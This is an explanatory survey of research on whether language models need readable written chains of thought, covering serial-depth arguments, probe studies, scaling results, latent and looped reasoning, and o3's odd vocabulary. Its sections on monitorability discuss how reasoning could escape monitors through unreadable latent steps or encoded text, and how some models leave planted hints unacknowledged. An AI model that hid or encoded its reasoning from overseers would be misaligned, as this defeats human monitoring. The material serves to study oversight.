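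The choice matters even more for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model's depth is only 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts count as readable. If they don't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which is usually 12 to 16 and can reach 48.

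### The bottleneck argument

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist drew a practical conclusion from the same facts in the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which calls the written tokens a bottleneck. When the serial steps exceed what fits in a single pass, any information one step needs from the previous one must go through those tokens, so a row of dots can't replace them.

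A model can pass on only a little information through each token it writes. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the limit is about 17 bits per token, while the model's internal state at each position consists of thousands of numbers. If an intermediate result doesn't fit into one token, the model has to spread it over several.

nostalgebraist's main point is that people can read what passes through. Researchers who study the inside of models work hard to translate small parts of a computation into something people can understand, and even then the translation is only approximate. With a chain of thought, the text is part of the computation itself and is already in human language.

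The essay also explains why the argument doesn't apply to easy questions. Imagine that someone takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control in time to finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". You would probably say "French", because you already knew the answer. A model that ignores a corrupted chain may be doing the same thing. When the model can produce the answer in one pass, the chain and the answer both come from the same knowledge, and the answer doesn't have to depend on the chain.

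However, information can also pass from one position to the next without being written as tokens, because each layer can read the internal numbers that the layer below it produced at earlier positions. A partial result from layer 40 is therefore available to layers 41 and above at every later position, but only a written token can take it back to layer 1. So the bottleneck limits how many steps the model can compute in a row without writing, but the text can still omit things that influence the answer. This helps to explain how the patient's sex could affect the answers in the study by Bürger and colleagues even when the model needed its chain of thought.

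The serial depth argument also doesn't show that the tokens have to be readable. The models in the theoretical proofs write gate values or the moves of a Turing machine rather than English. The extra steps don't have to be tokens, either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a model that runs its layers in a loop can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. nostalgebraist argues that we should expect readable text because models are already very good at using human language, so they are unlikely to develop a code unless training rewards hiding something. That is plausible, but it is a claim about training rather than serial depth.

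### Looking for the answer before the model writes it

If the written steps carry the computation, a model shouldn't have the answer until it has written most of them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, checked this with probes, which are small networks trained here to predict the final answer from a model's internal numbers at one point in the text. For each of 12 tasks, they trained the probes on up to 4,000 problems and tested them on up to 500. They probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning to produce short, decisive chains of reasoning.

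The clearest result comes from the Parity task, which asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The whole list is in the prompt, so a model that could count silently would have the answer before it wrote anything. The models went through the list digit by digit, and the probe stayed close to chance almost to the end, giving the right answer a probability of 0.51 for both models after the second-to-last digit. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. On another task, which asks whether a path connects two points, the probe's signal also appeared only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

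On questions that mainly test knowledge, such as those in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and in CommonsenseQA, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain. But these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply immediately. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has a vague sense of the answer at this stage but has not worked out a plan.

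They then used the early signal to decide when to skip the chain. If the probe was very confident within the first five tokens, they stopped Qwen3-32B and had it answer directly. They did this on 16% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 12% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points. So a model's internal state gives some indication of which questions it needs a chain for.

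A probe can miss information that the model stores in a form the probe can't detect. That seems unlikely to explain the Parity result, because the models also did little better than chance on Parity when they had to answer without a chain.

A bigger problem with using Parity to support the argument from depth is that Parity is a form of modular addition, not a serial problem. Li, Liu and colleagues note that a single-layer transformer can be enough for it. The finding that these models had no answer until they had counted the last digit is good evidence that they computed it through the written steps. It doesn't show that a lack of layers forced them to do so, and a model trained differently might count the digits in one pass.

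### Chain length and human thinking time

The view also predicts that harder problems need longer chains. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types, and compared the length of the models' chains with the time people took (McGovern Institute, *The cost of thinking*). They timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends too much on its hardware.

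The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer, both within each type of problem and between types. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and the ARC challenge was the most demanding. ARC shows pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to work out how one grid in each pair turns into the other, then apply the same change to a new grid. The models' training simply rewarded correct answers, and no one designed them to match people in this way.

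The match fits the idea that models write more when a problem has more dependent steps. It is weaker evidence that they need everything they write, because a hard problem also gives a model more chances to go wrong, check its work and start again, as o1-preview did over the miscounted word. The length also doesn't seem to follow a plan. Xu and colleagues mostly failed to predict the length of a chain from its first few tokens, except on tasks where the length follows the size of the input.

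De Varda doesn't think the models are necessarily reasoning in language. He notes that their chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and suggests that the computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the model. This is compatible with the argument from depth, since an abstract computation too long for one pass still has to save its intermediate results somewhere. But if he is right, the tokens may not have the same meaning for the model as for a human reader.

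## The view that larger models need written reasoning less

If a model needs written steps only when a task can't be done in one forward pass, then a model that can do more in each pass should need them for fewer tasks. Larger models plausibly can do more, partly because they usually have more layers, although depth grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. They also store more information, so a large model may be able to recall an answer that a small one has to work out in stages.

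### Where the claim comes from

The claim goes back to 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues. Their 175-billion-parameter chatbot relied heavily on its chain of thought for some sets of questions and hardly at all for others. Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model of a different size would rely on it more.

The researchers measured reliance on written reasoning by cutting chains short and by inserting mistakes. In one algebra question, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population has at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model followed the mistake, calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

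The researchers sampled 100 chains for each question, with an average length of four sentences. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the different places where they cut or altered the chain. (ARC here is a collection of school science questions, not the coloured-grid puzzle of the same name.)

| Question set | Accuracy without a chain | Score when the chain is cut short | Score when a mistake is added |
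|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

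The better the model did without a chain, the less the chain affected its answers. Part of this follows from arithmetic, because a model that gets 96% of questions right both with and without a chain can give different answers to at most 8% of them.

Running these tests on every size of model would have taken too much computing, so the researchers compared sizes by checking only how often a model's answer changed when they removed the whole chain. This simpler measure ranked the eight sets in much the same order as the full tests. They applied it to a family of chatbots ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

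On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, and on most sets the rate fell steadily between those two sizes. On all except AQuA and LogiQA, the 13-billion model relied on its chain more than any other model. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from a chain, and the researchers suspected that they weren't yet able to use one. So reliance rose with size as models became able to use a chain, then fell as they became able to answer without one.

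Lanham and colleagues had predicted the fall. They reasoned that a capable model may already predict the answer confidently, so the chain would rarely change it. To test this, they varied the difficulty of addition problems by giving the models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. Larger models changed their answers less often on every type of sum, and models of every size changed their answers less often on easier sums.

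The addition result is better evidence than the others about how much a model can compute in each pass. A model can score higher on a general-knowledge test by computing more in each pass or by remembering more, but few models will have memorised the total of eight particular numbers. Addition is still a favourable case for computing without written steps, because a model can add several pairs of numbers at once.

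These results support only the claim that once a model is good enough at a task to make use of a chain, making the model larger tends to reduce how often the chain changes its answer. In the researchers' words, this applies to models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" on a given task. The largest model they tested still gained 15 percentage points from its chain on AQuA, and none of the questions needed the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model may now write on a hard problem, so the results don't show that a large enough model would never need written reasoning.

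### Checking the result on other models

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on three openly available model families: Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), FLAN (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion).

The Pythia models showed the same rise and fall in reliance, but the peak came at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The smallest Pythia model picked the same letter for almost every AQuA problem, so its answers with and without a chain matched on 99.6% of them. A match that high would normally suggest that a model didn't need the chain, but this one got only about 20% of the problems right, no better than guessing among five options.

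To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and checked how often a model without a chain still picked the same letter. They then divided:

normalised score = (share of answers that stay the same with and without a chain) ÷ (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

For the smallest Pythia model, both shares are close to 1, so its score is about 1 and reflects only its habit. This correction made the rise and fall in the Pythia family much shallower. The Llama 2 models, which beat guessing on every set, still relied less on their chains of thought as they got larger. The FLAN-T5 models showed no particular trend on their own.

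The normalised score tracked accuracy closely. A straight line through the results accounted for 74% of the variation (an R² of 0.74), compared with 2.5% for the original measure. Bentham and colleagues argue that the score is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness, since a model's reasoning doesn't become less faithful just because the model gets more answers right.

Some of that correlation comes from the formula. A model that knows the right answer will still choose it when the options are reordered. With four options, it will therefore pick the same letter only about a quarter of the time, and dividing by a quarter multiplies its score by four. The criticism also weakens claims about faithfulness more than claims about need, because a measure of need should change when a model can get the right answer without written reasoning.

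The paper's appendix gives results for each size of Llama 2. The last two columns here are the differences, in percentage points, between the appendix's accuracy figures with and without a chain.

| Question set | Same answer, 7B | Same answer, 13B | Same answer, 70B | Gain from chain, 7B | Gain from chain, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 40% | 45% | 37% | −2 | +10 |
| MMLU | 59% | 63% | 56% | 0 | +12 |
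| TruthfulQA | 54% | 51% | 60% | +15 | +10 |
| LogiQA | 51% | 51% | 59% | −1 | −2 |
| ARC Challenge | 65% | 69% | 77% | 0 | −4 |
| OpenBookQA | 61% | 66% | 74% | −3 | −7 |
| HellaSwag | 55% | 54% | 66% | −7 | −16 |
| ARC Easy | 76% | 84% | 91% | −4 | −2 |

On six of the eight sets, the largest model gave the same answer with and without the chain more often than the smallest did. The rate was lower for the largest model on AQuA and MMLU, but the differences are small enough to be chance. On those two sets, the chain did not raise the smallest model's accuracy but added at least 10 points to the largest model's. This shows that a larger model can also be better at using a chain, which works against the trend that Lanham and colleagues found.

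Bentham and colleagues also repeated the addition test with Llama 2, using 2,000 problems of each type. If larger models rely less on a chain because the task has become easy for them, the decline should start at a smaller size for two-digit sums than for three-digit sums, which are harder. Instead, the 13-billion-parameter model relied on its chain the most for both types. The researchers note that three sizes may be too few to reveal a difference, so the test fails to confirm the original result but doesn't refute it.

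Another weakness of comparisons with and without a chain is that a model asked for only the answer may still write out its reasoning, so a large model that seems not to need a chain may have written one. In the multiple-choice tests, both teams avoided this by having the model choose a letter immediately. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote out reasoning in 41% of its supposedly direct answers, compared with 27% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and zero for the largest Mistral model. In about one in five pairs of models in the study, changing how the researchers obtained the direct answer reversed which model gained more from a chain.

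### The reply that easy questions are easy

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist argues that results like these sound more worrying than they are. Larger models are smarter, so more questions are easy for them, just as naming the language spoken in Paris is easy for people. nostalgebraist notes that Lanham and colleagues offered much the same explanation.

nostalgebraist also objects to what the tests count as faithful, which is that the answer should depend on the text of the chain and nothing else. If a researcher has put a false statement into the chain, a model can pass the test only by giving an answer it has good reason to think is wrong.

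This point is a good reply to anyone who reads the 2023 result as a sign that larger models hide their reasoning. It explains why larger models need written reasoning less, so it isn't evidence against that view. It leaves open whether larger models also rely less on written reasoning when a problem is still hard for them.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested this view on a task that is hard to do without writing. A model starts with the letters A to D in four boxes, reads a list of 2 to 24 swaps, and writes down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with an incorrect one and let the model continue. A model that works from what it has written should carry the error through to its answer.

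Across 25 openly available models, reliance on written reasoning rose with model size. The smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) carried the error through 16–18% of the time, and the largest (14 billion) 97–100%. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models followed the same pattern. A model that loses track of the boxes can't carry an error through correctly, so Xin also checked only the problems where a model's own steps had been right up to that point. On those problems, the smallest chat version of Qwen3 carried the error through 44% of the time, still far below the largest.

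Without a chain, the models that could do the task in writing did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps. They averaged 4.1%, and guessing among the 24 possible arrangements gives 4.2%. With only two swaps, accuracy without a chain rose from 9% for the smallest chat version of Qwen3 to 58% for the largest. So on the same task, larger models relied more on the chain for problems that required it, but solved more of the shortest problems without it.

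Xin's results fit the easy-question explanation well, but they come from a single artificial task and from models of at most 14 billion parameters, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. They can't show what much larger reasoning models would do with four or eight swaps.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, some containing a false equation such as 9 × 4 = 15, and had the models finish the work. The errors cut small models' accuracy by 50–60% and did much less harm to larger ones. The larger models' recovery doesn't show that they could do without writing, because they were free to write more steps after the error. The numbers needed to redo a false multiplication are also still in the question, as Xin points out, whereas a model can undo a wrong arrangement of boxes only by repeating every swap from the start without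 writing anything down.

The same split between easy and hard questions appears in reasoning models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the chain. A second model read the chain so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model finds one in the chain, the answer is already in the activations while the written reasoning still appears undecided.

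On MMLU, this happened often with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together as the chain went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its chain lagged behind what the probe could detect.

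Boppana and colleagues then compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained to imitate it. On MMLU, the probe's predictions at the start of the chain were more accurate for larger models, although the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were nearly the same. The researchers think this is probably because larger models store more knowledge in their parameters. They couldn't compare the models on GPQA-Diamond, which was too hard for the smaller ones. The result therefore shows that larger models recall more answers immediately, but not that they can do more steps of reasoning without writing them out. The addition and two-swap problems are better evidence of that ability, and tests of recent models that answer with no chain at all measure it more directly.

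### Size and faithfulness in newer models

Newer studies of what models disclose don't show that larger models give less honest accounts of their reasoning. The result from Lanham and colleagues can sound like evidence for this because they called their measure faithfulness.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints that favoured a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models and had almost no linear relationship with the number of parameters a model uses for each token (R² = 0.07). QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56% and 81%.

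Whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint is evidence about its faithfulness, not about whether the model needed to write it, so the R² of 0.07 neither supports nor undermines the view that larger models need written reasoning less.

It is also weak evidence about how size affects disclosure, because the 12 models come from nine families that differ in their training. Even the comparison between two sizes of OLMo depends on the grading method. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the chains, the 32-billion-parameter model acknowledged hints 81% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 57%. When Young instead used keyword matching and a panel of three other models, the larger model's rate was 72% and the smaller model's was 80%.

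On other measures, disclosure improves with size, at least up to a point. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models' explanations convey the factors behind their decisions. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models did better on every measure.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, and the observer then predicts its decision about a patient who differs in one or two respects. The explanations helped for all 18 models. Larger models' explanations were more useful in the Qwen 3 family and tended to be in Gemma 3, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models such as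 GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops making much difference beyond a modest level of ability.

### Trading size for reasoning effort

Model size and written reasoning can partly substitute for each other. OpenAI studied this in its 2025 work on monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. The company built models of increasing depth and width, and pretrained the largest with about 100 times as much compute as the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

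A smaller model at high effort could score close to a larger model at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The company had expected larger models to be harder to monitor at the same level of ability, because a model with more parameters does more computation per token and so has more opportunity to reason internally instead of in its chain of thought.

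This is good evidence that larger models need to write less to reach a given score. It is less clear whether they reason silently instead. A larger model might also write less because it makes fewer mistakes and spends less time correcting them, and OpenAI notes that smaller models may be worse at using a chain of thought. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend in monitorability. The comparison also covers only larger and smaller amounts of written reasoning, so it doesn't show how much larger a model would have to be to reach the same score with none.

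## The view that models need written tokens but not human language

A model that has to work in steps may not have to write them in English, because the argument from serial depth requires only that the result of one forward pass reaches the start of the next. On this view, reasoning models need the steps but use human language only because they learned from human text.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, make a case for letting models reason without human language. Most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, they argue, while a few require difficult planning, yet a model spends nearly the same computation on every token. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which language regions stayed largely inactive while people reasoned. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports a related argument from neuroscience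 that putting ideas into words can slow thinking.

The comparison with people is weak evidence about language models, which learned most of what they know from text. It also cuts both ways. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that people still rely on language a great deal, even if it isn't their main medium of thought. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that only the model can use.)

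A better argument is that a written token carries only a small part of what the top layer computed. Researchers have therefore built models that pass on the internal numbers instead. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025) calls this latent reasoning, as opposed to explicit reasoning in tokens. Latent reasoning goes further than the view requires because it also does without written tokens, but if it works, the steps don't have to be in any language.

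### Feeding a vector back in place of a word

At the end of an ordinary forward pass, the top layer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for the latest position. The system uses this vector to pick a token. The model then looks up a different vector that represents the token and feeds it into the bottom layer.

Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), skips the choice of token and feeds the top layer's vector straight into the bottom layer as the next input. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to text after a fixed number of vectors. Each vector takes one forward pass, so six vectors add as many sequential passes as six written tokens would.

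The researchers started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written solutions. In later stages of training, they replaced the first step of each solution with vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. The training rewarded the model only for predicting the text that came after the vectors, and did not specify what the vectors should contain.

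They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. A ProsQA puzzle gives a web of statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to find which category a given individual belongs to by following up to six links.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain in English | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
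| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Blank "pause" tokens, trained in the same stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| No vectors or pauses, trained in the same stages | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, Coconut was twice as accurate as answering immediately. It also beat the pause tokens by 10 points with the same staged training, so the content of the vectors helped. For one problem, decoding the first vector into words gave intermediate values from the calculation. The written chain was still almost 9 points more accurate than Coconut, but it used about 25 tokens compared with about 8.

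Coconut beat the written chain by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but most of that gain came from the staged training rather than from latent reasoning. After that training, models with blank pauses or nothing at all in place of the vectors came within two points of Coconut, so they hardly needed extra steps in any form. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not have been what limited models on this task.

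The researchers explain the ProsQA result by suggesting that a vector can keep several options open, while a written step has to name one. In one puzzle, the model first gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". One step later, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different option. This may accurately describe what the vectors do, but it can't explain much of the gain if models without vectors did nearly as well.

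The last row of the table is the best evidence about language. A model trained from the start to use vectors, with no written solutions to learn from, did no better than one that answered immediately. So written steps were necessary for learning the skill, at least with this training method. A model that had learned from them could later work without them, though it was less accurate on maths.

Another method, CODI, also depends on written reasoning, because it trains a model to match its internal numbers, at certain steps, to those of a teacher that writes its steps out. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies both methods on models of up to 4 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading laboratories' models. One obstacle to larger versions is training time. An ordinary model can process every position of a training text at once, but a Coconut model with n vectors has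 to make n + 1 passes one after another.

### Running the same layers again

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, are another way to add steps without adding words. They run the same layers several times before they produce each token.

The best-known example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). They report that extra loops greatly improved its performance on reasoning tasks, without specialised training data or written steps. They call the model a proof of concept.

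Looping usually adds much less hidden computation than Coconut could. In Coconut, each vector continues from the one before, so a long chain can be very deep. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that 1,000 Coconut steps would make a model's opaque serial depth 1,000 times that of a single pass. Running a whole model four times for each token makes it only four times as deep, however many tokens it writes, because the last loop's result must become a token before it can return to the bottom layer.

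Some looped designs are an exception. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a memory-saving option in Huginn. Each loop stores numbers that later positions can read. If the memory has room for five loops and the model runs ten, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop at the next position then reads the result of the sixth, so a calculation can get deeper with every token, whatever the token is. Such a model would need to keep writing tokens but could write any tokens, which is very close to this view.

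More loops don't always help. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-compiled survey of the research. Huginn used an average of 32 loops in training and could run 64 afterwards, but one 318-million-parameter design got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. Larger models have used fewer loops. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026 and the largest in the survey, uses two.

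### Whether leading laboratories use latent reasoning

No public evidence shows that a leading laboratory deploys a general-purpose model that replaces its written chain with vectors, as Coconut does. The nearest case is probably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source. Pachocki didn't deny the report. He replied to it with his statement comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's, and OpenAI referred Hashim to that statement when he asked for details.

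Some coverage overstated the change. Astra still writes a chain of thought, but Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, describes a looped model as one whose only output in human language is the final answer. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought. It adds computation before each token, so the model may need to write fewer tokens, but a larger model would have the same effect. If Astra is looped, it is therefore better evidence about how much a model can do in one pass than about whether its steps need to be in English.

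Critics worry mostly about future models. Greenblatt noted that Pachocki's statement would still be true if OpenAI had set the number of loops low but could easily raise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. In January, *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, had already advised developers to prefer, all else being equal, designs that need a written chain for serial reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much by looking inside a model.

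Google's DiffusionGemma is also a partial exception. Sheffield and colleagues note that it passes internal numbers as well as draft text from one round of revision to the next.

### Solving mazes after meaningless steps

A model could also keep writing tokens whose ordinary meaning has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to write a record of a maze search, called a trace, and then a path through the maze.

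The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore, picks the one that seems to lie on the shortest route, adds that square's neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Every step follows fixed rules, so a program can check whether a trace is valid, but no such check exists for reasoning in ordinary English.

Some of the models learned from 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, each with a correct trace. Even these models sometimes wrote a valid trace and then a wrong path, or an invalid trace and then a correct path. So the validity of the trace only imperfectly predicted whether the model would solve the maze.

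The researchers also trained models on swapped traces, where each maze came with the trace for a different maze. *Position* (2025), a paper by Kambhampati and colleagues that objects to calling such tokens thoughts, reports that accuracy stayed high whether the traces were all correct or all swapped, and fell only when the training data mixed the two. The paper suggests that a model benefits from a consistent pattern in its training data, whatever the pattern means.

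The result with swapped traces is good evidence that writing a trace can help a model even when the trace is useless as a search record, but weaker evidence that the steps can be in a private language. A trace for one maze contains no information about another, so imitating swapped traces doesn't train a model to put information about the current maze into them. The benefit may come from the extra positions at which the model can compute, as with filler tokens, or from some effect of the traces on training.

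The maze models could also store intermediate results in the answer itself. A path is a long series of moves, and a model writes it one token at a time, reading back each move before choosing the next. Even when the trace is meaningless, the answer gives the model a written record of its progress, which a one-word answer would not.

Kambhampati and colleagues extend their argument to commercial reasoning models. They note that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so there is little reason to think it makes the steps more valid. This is a good reason not to assume that a chain of reasoning is accurate. But the maze models were small and specialised, and they learned to imitate the traces in their training data. Models trained on human text can depend heavily on the content of their steps, as the larger models did in Xin's box-swapping test. The maze experiments show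 that training can produce a model that doesn't need meaningful steps, but not that today's reasoning models work this way.

### The odd vocabulary of o3

If reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, the language of the chain of thought might drift. The most discussed example is o3, a successor to o1. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published passages of o3's reasoning in which ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" recur in places where they make little sense.

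Some of o3's reasoning is more legible than this. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes an example from a test in which researchers told the model to minimise environmental impact and a user asked it to minimise costs.

Researchers disagree about why the odd words appear. The words might have acquired a private meaning that helps the model reason, or they might be leftovers that training never removed because they did no harm. In a talk called *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said that chains of thought might naturally drift away from legible English under heavy reinforcement learning. He said models already use words in idiosyncratic ways, but it was unclear how much this makes them harder to monitor.

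Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) found evidence for both explanations. When models had to answer using only the legible parts of their chains, accuracy fell by more than half, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But cutting text out of a chain can also disrupt a model for other reasons, so this result doesn't show that the models needed to write illegibly. When Jose sampled many chains for the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to lead to a correct answer, which suggests that the models could have done just as well in plainer language.

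A private code would also have to be fairly elaborate to hide a whole line of reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model that uses "good" to mean "bad". They think a model is unlikely to stumble on a sophisticated scheme of this kind for all of English.

One way to look for a code is to paraphrase the model's reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did. Sheffield and colleagues mention a similar experiment from a developer's system card. The developer trained a base model (one that had not yet had reinforcement learning) on reasoning written by the finished model, and separately trained it on paraphrases of that reasoning. Performance was similar either way, so the exact words probably carried little hidden information. The test can't rule out a code that a model uses only rarely.

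Later models show no clear slide into a private language. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the company has seen no evidence of the model hiding its reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. The same document reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on reading chains than before:

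- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI has to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They have become much smarter without writing any reasoning at all.

Drift away from English is not on his list. A chain can become less informative while every sentence in it remains readable.

### Why human language may be hard to leave

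The argument against this view starts with how models are trained. Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions and arguments, so it has practice using each word roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever already leads to right answers, which at first is mostly reasoning in human language.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* says language may be a "strong local optimum". This means that small departures from it make the model worse, so training tends to stay there even if a better method exists further away, and reaching that method might take a great deal of training. The post adds that developers have reason to stay with language because recurrent models train more slowly and readable chains of thought have business value. But it also notes that developers now put a growing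 share of their effort into training after pretraining, which could make switching away from language more worthwhile.

The Coconut results fit this view. Latent reasoning worked when training began with written steps and gradually removed them, and failed when the model had to learn a method from questions and answers alone. But one failure with GPT-2 doesn't show how hard the switch would be for a model thousands of times larger. The switch may be easier with a different design, since Huginn learned to use extra loops without any special examples of reasoning.

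Developers could also keep separate written tokens and drop only their meanings. Sheffield and colleagues describe a 2026 method called abstract chain of thought, which adds new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trains the model to reason with them, without encouraging any link to human words. Of these designs, this one matches the view most closely. It also shows that a model that needs written tokens might not write readable ones, since it could keep the same number of steps and the same bottleneck while using tokens that people can't read.

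Ciphers offer a more direct test for existing models, because they change the written form of the reasoning but not the underlying language. Guo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reported that models able to translate an unfamiliar cipher reason much worse in it, but that they have little trouble with rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet.

Models' success with rot-13 is evidence against the claim that a chain of reasoning has to be in text people can read at a glance. Rot-13 has long been common on the internet, so models have probably seen plenty of it. Their trouble with unfamiliar ciphers shows that knowing a code is not enough to reason well in it. These results suggest that a model needs a written form it has practiced enough, and that this need comes from training. More practice might remove it, so it is a much weaker need than the one created by the limit on how many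 steps fit in one pass.

A model that writes in rot-13 may still use English internally. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a model to write its reasoning in rot-13 and then converted its internal numbers, layer by layer, into the tokens they most resembled. They could read much of the reasoning in English, most accurately in the middle-to-late layers. The model seems to have worked out in English what to write, then encoded it near the end of each pass.

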